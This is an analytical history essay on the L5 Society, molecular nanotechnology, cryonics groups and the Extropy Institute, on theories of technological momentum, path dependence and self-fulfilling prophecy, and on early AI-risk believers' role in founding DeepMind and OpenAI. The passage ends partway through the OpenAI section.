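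The historian Patrick McCray tells the first two stories in *The Visioneers* (2012). According to Technology Liberation Front (2013), he found the word "futurist" too broad and coined "visioneer" instead. The Space Review's review of the book quotes his definition of a visioneer as someone who develops a broad vision of how technology could radically change the future, does research and engineering to advance it, and promotes it to the public and policymakers. This excludes most science fiction writers, who seldom do the engineering, and most engineers, who leave the promotion to someone else. Visioneers also attract followers, who may take an idea in directions its author dislikes.

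### The L5 Society

In 1969, Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, asked his students whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. He answered in *Physics Today* in 1974 that people could live inside enormous rotating structures, where the spin would imitate gravity. They could build these from lunar rock, which is much cheaper to launch than material from Earth. The colonists would support themselves by making satellites that collect sunlight and beam the energy to Earth. McCray sees the plan as a reaction to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that warned of collapse as humanity used up the Earth's resources.

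Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small electronics company in Arizona, founded the L5 Society in August 1975. L5 is a point on the Moon's orbit, equally far from the Earth and the Moon, where a colony could stay without using fuel. The Hensons promised that the society would disband at a mass meeting there. *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986) reports that the society had 126 members that November and about 9,500 in 1984, many of them science fiction readers. Members included both environmentalists and libertarians, and the society's well-known supporters included both Timothy Leary, who had promoted LSD, and the conservative senator Barry Goldwater. *Brief History of the L5 Society* (Brandt-Erichsen, 1994) recalls that members believed they would live in space themselves.

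These hopes had some official support. In 1976 a senior NASA official said it would be "a cinch to inhabit L5", and that a colony of 10,000 people was possible by 1990 if the public backed it. A NASA summer study the following year described a project that could start in 1985 and have three solar power satellites working by 1992. But the study assumed that the Space Shuttle would make launches much cheaper and fly 60 times a year. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year, and launches stayed expensive.

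The society's longest-running quarrel was with O'Neill. He worried that the Hensons' abrasive style would bring bad publicity, and by 1976 he was keeping his distance. Keith Henson thought O'Neill wanted more control over the idea than anyone could have.

In 1979 a United Nations committee finished drafting the Moon Treaty, which would have made the Moon's resources the "common heritage" of humanity. The L5 Society's leaders feared it would deter private mining and allow officials to search people's homes in space without a warrant. One board member favoured the treaty and another reportedly thought fighting it would waste money, but the board voted to fight it. The board hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lobbyist, who trained the society's members to brief congressional staff. That November, two senior senators urged the State Department not to sign the treaty, and the United States never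 signed it.

Members were proud of this victory, but Michaud thinks they owed most of it to stronger allies. Ratiner was already fighting similar rules for seabed mining, and the politicians who helped him cared mainly about the seabed. Hardly anyone lobbied for the Moon Treaty. It is also unclear whether defeating it helped anyone settle space. The Space Review's *Beyond UNISPACE* argues that the treaty, with a suitable agreement on how to apply it, could make commercial asteroid mining easier.

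In 1980 the L5 Society campaigned for solar power satellites after the Carter administration had dropped $5.5 million for further studies of them from its budget. Volunteers set up a phone tree, in which each person calls several others, and kept one Senate office's telephone ringing for a week. The senator changed sides, but Congress still let the programme die, which ended any hope of reaching L5 soon.

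The society then turned to more conventional aims, such as a space station, and mentioned colonies less and less. Some members, including both Hensons, became advocates of missile defence in space. In 1987 the society merged with the National Space Institute, a more respectable group that the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had helped to found. Mark Hopkins, who negotiated for L5, explains in the National Space Society's *The Merger* (2012) that the talks took three years because each side feared the other's culture would dominate. L5 contributed its volunteers and local chapters, while the institute had 2.4 times as many members and far more money. The merged society kept the goal of settling space, and one of its executive directors later became deputy head of NASA.

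### Molecular nanotechnology

Drexler was O'Neill's first research assistant on space colonies and lobbied on L5's behalf against the Moon Treaty, then turned to very small machines. *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "molecular assemblers", which would position molecules precisely enough to build almost anything, including more assemblers. They would make goods without pollution, greatly extend human life and open up the solar system. Drexler also warned that self-copying assemblers, like intelligent machines, could endanger humanity and all other life. He and Christine Peterson, another of the L5 lobbyists, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies. Space activists were among his first followers, and Reason's *The Conquest of the Future* names the software entrepreneurs Mitch Kapor and John Walker as early supporters.

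Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who said that *Engines of Creation* had started him in nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between them. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction. He said that because the fingers would be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

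Drexler replied that none of his designs had such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours, as they do when an enzyme works. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, so they cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials that modern technology depends on. An assembler that worked without water, he said, would require a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler said he had in mind something more like a factory, in which computer-controlled arms would bring molecules together in exactly the right position and so prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought such positioning would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably. He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children" with stories of self-replicating robots.

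Drexler was right that the argument about fingers did not apply to his proposal. Smalley's objection about the number of usable reactions was much stronger, because only experiments could answer it, and Drexler had mostly theory and computer models.

By then the quarrel was also about money. In 2003 Congress passed an act that would raise federal spending on nanotechnology to more than $1 billion a year by 2008. An early version included a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's later name for his goal, was feasible. The final version limited the study to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, as they do when water freezes. The New Atlantis (2004), which sympathised with Drexler, objected that this made the study useless as a test of his ideas, because chemists had already achieved self-assembly. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry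 group, had admitted asking Senate staff to remove the original study. The alliance's president dismissed Drexler's ideas as "futuristic sci-fi notions", according to Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) considered the wider question anyway. It explained that simple self-assembly cannot make very complex products, because it has no way to correct mistakes. Suppose that each of 10,000 parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of joining wrongly. The chance of a flawless product is then

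0.9999^10,000 = 37%,

and with 100,000 parts it falls below 0.005%. Drexler's machines might avoid this problem, but the council could not predict how well they would work, since nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, and also to studies of elevators into space. Rockets later worked, and nobody has built a space elevator. The council recommended paying for experiments.

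The national programme thus kept the word "nanotechnology", which Drexler had popularised, but spent its money largely on chemistry and new materials. Early products included stain-resistant trousers and better sunscreens. Some of Drexler's supporters believe that scientists and companies suppressed his version. The physicist Richard Jones replies in Soft Machines' *New Dawn Fades?* that science is too competitive for this, because anyone who built an assembler would have become famous, whatever Smalley thought. This is a good reason to doubt that a few Americans could have stopped the technology if it had been within reach. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that they slowed it down, because chemists who wanted to build an assembler would still have needed grants.

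### Cryonics

Many cryonicists have hoped that Drexler's nanotechnology would one day repair and revive the people they freeze. Until then, someone has to keep refilling the liquid nitrogen or the bodies will thaw, so a cryonics group can't stop for a year and start again the way an L5 chapter could.

The first cryonics groups were very bad at keeping people frozen. Perry (1992, updated 2014) counts 17 documented freezings up to 1973, and only one of those people, James Bedford, was still frozen. Bedford was frozen in January 1967, and his devoted son stored him in several places for about two decades before handing him over to Alcor, a cryonics organisation.

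Most of the failures involved money. The organisations usually relied on relatives to keep paying, and the relatives had generally made no plans to be frozen themselves. One family gave up after two weeks. A son who had been paying for his father moved to Australia and stopped. According to Best's *A History of Cryonics*, Robert Nelson, president of the Cryonics Society of California, took most of his cases as charity or on a pay-as-you-go basis. In 1969 Nelson and a mortician cut open a capsule that held one body and added three more. Nelson later lowered the capsule into a vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles. After the relatives' money ran out, he seems to have let all four bodies thaw without telling anyone.

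A total of nine people thawed at Chatsworth, and the press found out in 1979. Relatives sued, and the court awarded them nearly a million dollars, finding Nelson liable for fraud and both him and the mortician liable for intentionally causing emotional distress. The mortician's insurance paid $400,000, while Nelson, who had little money, paid only his lawyers. Some cryonicists called Nelson a liar and even a mass murderer, while others sympathised with him for trying to run a storage service on almost no money.

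Care by a devoted relative did not guarantee preservation either. Nicholas DeBlasio, a policeman, spent years looking after the frozen bodies of his wife and another woman in a New Jersey vault. He checked their capsule only every seven weeks, when the nitrogen had nearly run out, and it had no gauge to show the level. In 1978 someone broke the ice on its lid with a heavy tool and damaged the insulation. After further failures, DeBlasio gave up in 1980. Mike Darwin, a cryonicist who helped remove the bodies, said the two women had lost their chance because of poor judgment rather than a lack of money.

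Perry concludes that only people who have arranged to be frozen themselves should look after those already frozen, because they will fight harder to keep them frozen. He also recommends preserving just the head when money is short, and notes that none of the failures was a head-only case. Alcor now requires members to arrange funding in advance, usually through life insurance. Storage failures have become rare, which suggests that cryonicists learned from the earlier ones.

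The storage still has to last for a very long time. An organisation with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have a

0.98^100 = 13%

chance of lasting a century. Alcor's members are aware of the problem, and Alcor's *Cryonics* (2020) ran a cover article on how to sustain an organisation for over a hundred years. Revival is a separate problem, which better storage cannot solve. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, by a developer of preservation techniques, says that it is now possible to preserve the information that makes up a person's memories, provided that current neuroscience is right. Nobody can yet extract that information or revive a frozen person, and perhaps nobody ever will.

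### The Extropy Institute

Max More and Tom Bell, who also wrote as Tom Morrow, founded the Extropy Institute in the early 1990s. It brought together people who wanted to live in space, extend their lives or become more intelligent. The Observer described its followers as fighting "all that doomy stuff about finite resources", which had also motivated O'Neill. The groups already shared some people. In 1991, for example, Alcor's magazine carried columns by both More and Keith Henson. The extropians' main quarrel was over their libertarian politics, and it helped push other transhumanists to start a separate association in 1998.

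The Extropy Institute's board voted unanimously in May 2006 to close the institute. The institute's *Next Steps* (2006) said that its mission was "essentially completed". The claim had some basis, since the mission was to develop a philosophy, encourage debate and create a culture of activists, and the institute had never undertaken to build anything. It had held five conferences and run a journal and well-known email lists.

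Others gave less flattering reasons. A former board member, writing for the Lifeboat Foundation, said the institute had little financial support. Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* argued that it had effectively finished a few years earlier, when its leaders chose not to expand it as the Foresight Institute had done. These explanations are compatible with the official one. The institute had spread its ideas cheaply over the internet, and once people could discuss them elsewhere, they had less reason to pay for the institute.

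### Why people joined, and why they split

L5's members resembled the people at a rationalist meetup. Reason describes them as mostly educated white men, and many were libertarians or science fiction fans. They also wanted to do something important. Keith Henson said he "wanted to be one of the people who change history". For a few, having a cause may have mattered more than the technology, since Michaud notes that some leaders of space groups came from environmental and anti-war movements that had passed their peak. In the early cryonics groups, by contrast, many of the people paying the bills were grieving relatives rather than believers.

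The communities split for different reasons. O'Neill fell out with the Hensons over style and control before the plan for space colonies had either succeeded or failed. Cryonicists turned on one another after a disaster. In nanotechnology, success caused the split, because once large government grants were available, scientists and companies had a strong reason to disown Eric Drexler, who talked about dangerous robots.

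Nanotechnology is probably the closest parallel to AI. In both cases a small group made an idea famous, and much richer organisations then took it up. But the national nanotechnology programme dropped Drexler's main goal, whereas the leading AI laboratories openly adopted AGI as their goal. AI's early enthusiasts have therefore had much more reason to feel vindicated than Drexler's followers, and people who feared AGI have had more reason to be alarmed.

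### Where the people and ideas went

Many people moved from one of these groups to another. More later became head of Alcor. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist whose calculations Drexler had cited against Smalley, joined the editorial board of Alcor's magazine. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both been on the extropians' mailing list, and in 2002 Bostrom still ranked nanotechnology above superintelligence as a threat.

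Bostrom later led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Drexler also worked on AI. The institute closed in 2024 after 19 years. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits its researchers with being among the first to write about superintelligent AI in academic journals and bestselling books. The early AI safety community therefore included people who were used to thinking about a technology that could copy itself and escape control, and who had already seen most scientists dismiss the idea.

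O'Neill's ideas survived mainly among space entrepreneurs. The Space Review notes that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and a rocket company, advocated space colonies in a 1982 high-school speech. McCray told Leachman (2013), in *UC Santa Barbara History Professor's Book Elucidates, Celebrates 'Visioneers'*, that the futures O'Neill and Drexler imagined "are not failed futures", because they influenced later work. That seems fair, but this kind of influence is easy to exaggerate, because a historian who traces a successful company back to an old enthusiasm cannot easily tell whether its founder would have started it anyway.

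### Why devotion was not enough

L5 had many committed members. Hopkins estimated in 1984 that 300 of them were giving it at least 20 unpaid hours a week. Together, that was at least 6,000 hours a week, equivalent to 150 full-time staff, for a society with a budget of about a third of a million dollars. But their work could not make rockets cheaper, and the other groups also depended on things their members could not supply themselves.

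| | What members could do | What they needed from others | Did they get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L5 Society | Write studies, lobby and run chapters | Cheap launches and very large public spending | No |
| Drexler's followers | Publish designs and hold conferences | Chemists and funders willing to attempt the key experiments | Very little |
| Cryonics groups | Keep bodies frozen, after a bad start | A way to revive them | Not so far |
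| Extropy Institute | Spread a philosophy | Steady donations | Not enough |

Space colonies and molecular assemblers never gained momentum, meaning they never attracted so much investment and so many institutions and skilled workers that stopping them became difficult. One likely reason is that they offered few useful products along the way. A solar power satellite would have cost a fortune before it delivered any electricity, and a partly built assembler would have had no value to customers. AI laboratories, by contrast, could put the income from chatbots and coding assistants into building better systems. This difference probably mattered more than how strongly people believed in each technology.

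Four cases cannot establish how often such communities get what they expect. Even if each had an even chance of success, all four would fail

0.5^4 = 6%

of the time. That calculation also treats the cases as independent, which they were not. Drexler came out of L5, and many cryonicists were counting on Drexler. These groups are also among the best documented. Michaud lists six other space-colonisation groups from 1976, including a religious one in Oregon and one in Seattle that called itself part of a "hard-core capitalist revolutionary movement". Most of the early groups folded or stayed small, and some may have left little more than a line in a newsletter. The survivorship bias that distorts the study of failed prophecies is a problem here too.

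Choosing groups whose technology never arrived creates the opposite bias, because it overlooks communities that got the technology they wanted. Around 1930 von Braun belonged to a club of German rocket enthusiasts who dreamed of space travel, and he later led the development of the rocket that took people to the Moon. The German army and then the American government funded his work on a scale that neither O'Neill nor Drexler ever obtained.

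## What do technological momentum and path dependence explain?

Historians and economists have separately tried to explain why people can shape a technology easily at first and hardly at all later. The historians' account, technological momentum, covers large systems such as electricity supply. The economists' account, path dependence, describes how early choices, some accidental, can settle which of several technologies everyone uses. A related idea from sociology, the self-fulfilling prophecy, explains how a belief about the future can help to bring it about. These ideas come from studies of power stations, typewriters and banks, but they also help to show when a small group of believers could matter.

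### Electric power in London and Chicago

The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of technological momentum because he was dissatisfied with two existing ideas. One was technological determinism, which holds that technology causes social change and that society has little influence on technology. Merritt Roe Smith's *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994) traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists.

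Social constructivists hold that social groups decide what a technology becomes. Their standard example is the bicycle. In the late nineteenth century, racing cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men wanted different things from a bicycle, and manufacturers built very different machines for them. On this view, one design survived because of the relative strength of these groups, and engineering alone could not have determined which. *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* notes the common criticism that this approach underplays larger structures such as class and the economic system.

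In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Hughes compared electricity in London and Chicago early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single system, with a few large power stations and low costs. Greater London had 65 electricity companies, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies. A Londoner's toaster, office lights, street lamps and reading lamp might each run on a different kind of electricity.

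The difference came from laws, not from any lag in British physics or engineering. Laws dating back to 1882 kept electricity companies within the boundaries of parishes and other local authorities so that local governments could regulate or buy them. According to American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes also found that nervous town councils in Victorian England had stopped electrification completely for years.

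Older systems were much harder for politicians to influence. In 1905 General Electric set up the Electric Bond and Share Company, which financed, designed and helped manage local electricity companies across the United States. By the 1920s it rivalled a large railway in capital, customers and influence over governments. Engineers had built careers on its technology, engineering schools were training more of them, and factories and towns relied on the power, so they all had reasons to keep the system growing.

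Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for his view of how technological systems change as they age. He thought that social constructivists were mostly right about young systems and determinists about mature ones. He counted banks, regulators and schools as parts of an electric power system, along with the generators. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) quotes his view that historians can study all large-scale technology this way.

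A system's momentum can also outlast its purpose. During the First World War, the German chemical company BASF built plants that made nitrogen compounds for explosives and fertiliser at high temperature and pressure. Peacetime demand was too small for these plants, so the company's managers and engineers looked for other ways to use them and their own skills. They made methanol, then invested heavily in making gasoline from coal. The Nazi government later bought large amounts of this gasoline.

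Some people build momentum on purpose. After the Second World War, leading scientists of the Manhattan Project expected the United States to make a few atomic bombs and then stop. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, instead enlarged its uranium plant, established new national laboratories and paid for nuclear research at universities. Each step gave more people a reason to want the programme to continue.

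### How momentum breaks

Hughes thought momentum could be broken, for example by a very large outside event such as the Great Depression. Investors in electricity holding companies lost huge sums, the public turned against the companies' owners, and in 1935 Congress barred the companies from owning utilities scattered across unconnected areas. Reagan's missile defence programme, which some former space-colony campaigners had supported, kept its momentum until the Soviet Union was no longer a military threat.

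People can also redirect a system by putting pressure on several parts of it at once. In the 1970s American car makers moved from large cars to smaller, cleaner ones because an oil embargo had raised the price of gasoline, buyers had turned to small imported cars, and environmentalists had won laws on pollution and fuel economy. When campaigners later proposed much stricter measures around Los Angeles, oil refiners, car makers, trade unions and motorists jointly opposed them.

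The main problem with Hughes's account is that it can become circular. If the only evidence that a system has momentum is that nobody has stopped it, momentum can't explain why nobody has stopped it. A proper test would measure momentum in advance, for example by how much equipment has no other use and how many people have skills that only this system needs. It would then compare how much systems with more and less momentum changed under similar pressure. Hughes relied on detailed histories of cases he chose, which are good for showing how momentum works but not how often it does. Some systems also last simply because they are useful, and Chicago would have had good reason to keep its electricity supply even if nobody's career had depended on it.

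### The QWERTY keyboard

A standard example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. The economic historian Paul David used it in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), where he defined a path-dependent process as one whose outcome can depend heavily on events far in the past, including chance ones.

Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. The machine also printed where the typist couldn't see, so a jam could produce a whole line of the same letter before anyone noticed. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. Remington, the gun maker that took over production in 1873, made the last changes, which put every letter of "TYPE WRITER" in the top row so that salesmen could type the name quickly.

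QWERTY had only a small lead at the start of the 1880s, when there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Some rival typewriters had no metal arms to jam and used a more sensible "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row, DHIATENSOR, had all the letters needed to type over 70% of English words.

David thinks that touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, decided the contest, because its inventors had adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had, so each new QWERTY user made the layout more attractive to the next. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could change one cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

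David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system. His main evidence was a keyboard that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. US Navy experiments in the 1940s reportedly found that the speed typists gained by switching to it repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how such a result could happen even if everyone behaved sensibly. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected his 1983 paper over six years before it appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Page notes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that it has since been cited over 13,000 times.

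The model applies to technologies with increasing returns, which become more valuable as more people adopt them. This may happen because engineers learn from experience how to improve the technology, or because users benefit from being compatible with one another. For instance, a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of its neighbours use it, as the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains.

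Suppose that two new technologies, A and B, are competing to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, choose whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A, valuing it at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the value of a technology for everyone. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, a person who naturally prefers B will choose A when

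8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, or *a* − *b* > 20.

At first, people follow their own tastes. Once A is 21 adopters ahead, everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. The same is true of B. If the two types arrive at random in equal numbers, the lead goes up or down by one each time, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes. On average, one side gets 21 ahead after

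21² = 441 adopters

If anyone who finds the two technologies equally valuable follows their own taste, each technology has an even chance of winning. An observer who knew everyone's preferences, but not the order in which people would arrive, could be sure that one would take the market, but not which one.

In this example the two technologies are equally good overall, so lock-in does little harm. But the worse technology can also win. Suppose instead that everyone values A at 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B at 8 plus 0.3 for each. The first person chooses A, which makes it more attractive to the second, and so on. After 100 people A is worth 20, but if they had all chosen B, it would be worth 38. Nobody will now choose B, because without any users it is still worth only 8. To get it started, someone would have to subsidise about

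(20 − 8) / 0.3 = 40

adopters in a row, beginning with a subsidy of 12. A small subsidy would achieve nothing.

Small accidents can decide a close contest but will rarely defeat a technology that clearly suits more people. In the first example, if the share of people who naturally prefer A rises from 50% to 51%, A wins about 70% of the time. If 55% prefer it, A wins 98.5% of the time.

Some technologies don't have increasing returns. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur gave the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as engineers run out of good places for dams. Technologies like this tend to share the market. Two technologies can also coexist if the benefits of further adoption eventually run out.

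The simple model leaves out expectations, which Arthur and David both thought could make lock-in more likely. Suppose people in the first example also care about how many others will adopt each technology later, and everyone expects A to finish 30 ahead. Someone who naturally prefers B now values A at 8 + 3 = 11 and B at 10, so even the first person to arrive will choose A. Everyone after them does the same, so the expectation comes true without chance playing a part, just as it would have if everyone had expected B to finish 30 ahead.

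### How often does lock-in do harm?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are David's best-known critics. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they reviewed typing experiments and studies by ergonomists and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's keyboard. According to a critique archived on Yarchive, the Navy study measured the Dvorak typists on their first and last days of training, but averaged the first four and last four days for the QWERTY typists. This understates the QWERTY group's improvement, because its starting figure already includes some training.

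Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, generally supports David and Arthur, but he cites figures from Liebowitz and Margolis in which the Dvorak keyboard is only 2.3% to 6.2% faster than QWERTY. If retraining takes 100 hours and a typist types for four hours a day, a 30% gain in speed would make up the lost time in about five months. A 5% gain saves about 11 minutes a day, so it would take more than two years of working days. Most typists who kept QWERTY were probably not making a mistake.

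The Apple IIc computer of the 1980s provided a rough test, because it had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak's layout. Apple advertised that typists would become 20–40% faster. Computers have offered the layout ever since, but very few people use it. If the gain were that large, many people who type for a living would surely have switched.

Liebowitz and Margolis make a more general argument in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They accept that the past influences the future, but regard this as obvious. They reject the much stronger claim that markets often leave people stuck with the wrong technology. That would be a market failure only if a better choice was available, people could have recognised it, and the benefit of switching exceeded the cost. They think this combination is rare.

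Laboratory evidence gives them some support. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had volunteers choose between competing products, and the volunteers never stayed stuck with the worse one, according to Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). They concluded that the danger "lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But the volunteers hadn't spent years learning to use a product or built a factory to make it, and David thought these investments mattered most.

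David had said from the start that a single story could not establish how often such things happen. He later complained that his critics were substituting doubts about one keyboard's history for an argument against the theory. Both sides have a point. Liebowitz and Margolis have badly weakened the claim that QWERTY does much harm, but they could test it only because a finished rival keyboard existed. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have become as good as gasoline cars if engineers had worked on them for as long, but nobody can test that because the further work never took place.

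Lock-in can also be harmless. The British drive on the left and the French on the right, and neither side is much better, but no driver can safely switch alone. A government can change the rule for everyone at once, as Sweden did in 1967. This kind of lock-in is a coordination problem, which people with enough authority can sometimes solve quickly.

### Prophecies that fulfil themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 article of that name. He defined it as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His main illustration was an imaginary bank in 1932, which is sound until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change when astronomers predict its return.

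One of Merton's real examples was American trade unions that excluded black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Because they were shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of black workers took work from employers whose staff were on strike. Black workers virtually stopped breaking strikes in industries where unions began to admit them. This change is good evidence that the unions' belief had been self-fulfilling.

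Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, bases a general test on this comparison, asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. He adds that at least some of those involved must misunderstand what is happening. The depositors think they have discovered that the bank is weak, when they have ruined it. Driving on the left doesn't qualify as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because British drivers know they do it only because everyone else does.

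Merton also mentioned the "suicidal prophecy", which causes people to prevent what it predicts. People who warn that AI will cause a catastrophe usually hope their warnings will work this way. If they did, the forecasters would look wrong, and critics would find it hard to tell whether people had averted a disaster or there was never going to be one.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied Merton's idea to technology. He argued that a technical trend may continue partly because engineers and investors expect it to, and so put their effort and money into it. MacKenzie had studied nuclear missile guidance, where greater accuracy might look like the natural direction of progress. According to Hughes, he found that one laboratory pursued accuracy largely because it was good at it, while others put more emphasis on reliability and cost.

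Moore's law is the most famous possible case of a promise turning into a requirement across a whole industry. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. Chip companies came to treat the trend as a timetable, since they expected to lose customers to competitors if they fell behind it. From the early 1990s the industry also published road maps showing what chip companies would need from the makers of materials and machinery, and when.

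The belief probably helped keep the trend regular, because thousands of companies could plan for the same date. But it could not have kept the trend going if smaller transistors had been physically impossible. Engineers also expected processor speeds to keep rising, and people made similar plans around that trend. Around 2000, Intel was looking forward to chips of 10 gigahertz, but heat became too great a problem and speeds levelled off at less than half of that.

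By Biggs's definition, Moore's law is at most a partial case of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because many engineers knew that the trend depended on their own efforts and treated it more like a shared target. It came closer to a self-fulfilling prophecy for investors who thought it was a law of nature. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen on the broader point that even if technological determinism is false, it has real effects when influential people believe it. For example, an AI researcher who believes the technology is coming anyway may stay in the job for that reason, and so help to develop it.

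### Where believers can make a difference

The three accounts make different predictions, and different evidence would count against them.

| | Prediction | Evidence against it | Where believers enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological momentum | A system becomes harder to redirect as investment, specialised skills and dependent organisations build up | Mature systems change as easily as young ones under similar pressure | As investors and trained people |
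| Path dependence | Similar places can end up with different technologies because of different early events | Places with different early events keep arriving at the same technology | As early adopters and authors of standards |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | A different belief would have led to a different outcome | The outcome is the same whether or not people expect it | As people who spread a shared goal and act on it |

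Believers matter most before a technology can attract ordinary customers and investors. Sholes kept working on his typewriter for six years partly because of his partner James Densmore, a promoter with what David calls "bullying optimism". After touch typists had learned QWERTY, their training kept the layout in use whether or not they thought it was good. A community may therefore have its greatest effect by persuading a few people to invest money or learn a skill early, because others will then have practical reasons to follow.

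Arthur's model gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose that in the first example, with evenly divided tastes, ten devoted supporters of A adopt it before anyone else arrives. A is then 11 adopters from victory and 31 from defeat, and its chance of winning rises from 50% to

31 / (11 + 31) = 74%.

Ten devoted supporters can do less for an unpopular technology. If 55% of people naturally prefer A, ten early supporters of B raise B's chance of winning from 1.5% to about 11%. If the same ten people arrive when A is ahead by 31 or more, A's lead stays above 20. They then make no difference unless they persuade others to choose B too.

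Even a community that determined which design won may not have affected how soon the technology arrived. David calls Sholes the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. With so many people trying, someone would almost certainly have sold a successful machine even if Sholes and Densmore had not, but it might well have had a different keyboard.

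## Did these communities help create the momentum they expected?

People who expected transformative AI helped start or fund DeepMind (which Google later bought), OpenAI and Anthropic, three companies that now lead the field. Court exhibits, grant records and a company register make it fairly easy to check who met whom and who paid. It is much harder to say what difference these people made, because richer organisations were already working on the same technology. The communities probably had more influence on who leads AI than on whether advanced AI would arrive.

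### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer from London, gave a talk about building AGI at the Singularity Summit, the conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly to have a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the event. Thiel had said at the previous year's summit that he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the singularity taking too long.

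Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which players value equally. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he later said, according to Business Insider. Thiel agreed to meet Hassabis and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day, and invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind first raised. When Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million, Thiel's fund owned 27% of the shares and Hassabis 21%, according to register figures in Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*.

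Accounts of DeepMind's funding often name Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded a Cambridge centre on existential risk, as a second early backer. He corrected this in a reply to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. His fund missed the first round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Hassabis's ambition predated the summit. He had been planning a career in AI since he was about 20, and in 1997 he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. He would surely have looked for money elsewhere if Thiel had refused. But 70% of DeepMind's first money came from Thiel through the summit, and there can't have been many other investors interested in AGI in 2010.

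Worry about AGI also affected DeepMind's sale to Google. Hodson reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games, so Hassabis could bargain. The companies signed an agreement that gave an ethics board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might build. One source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board, but the companies did not publish its membership, so outsiders could not judge how independent the board was.

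### Why OpenAI began

Early in 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email he sent Elon Musk that May, saying it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

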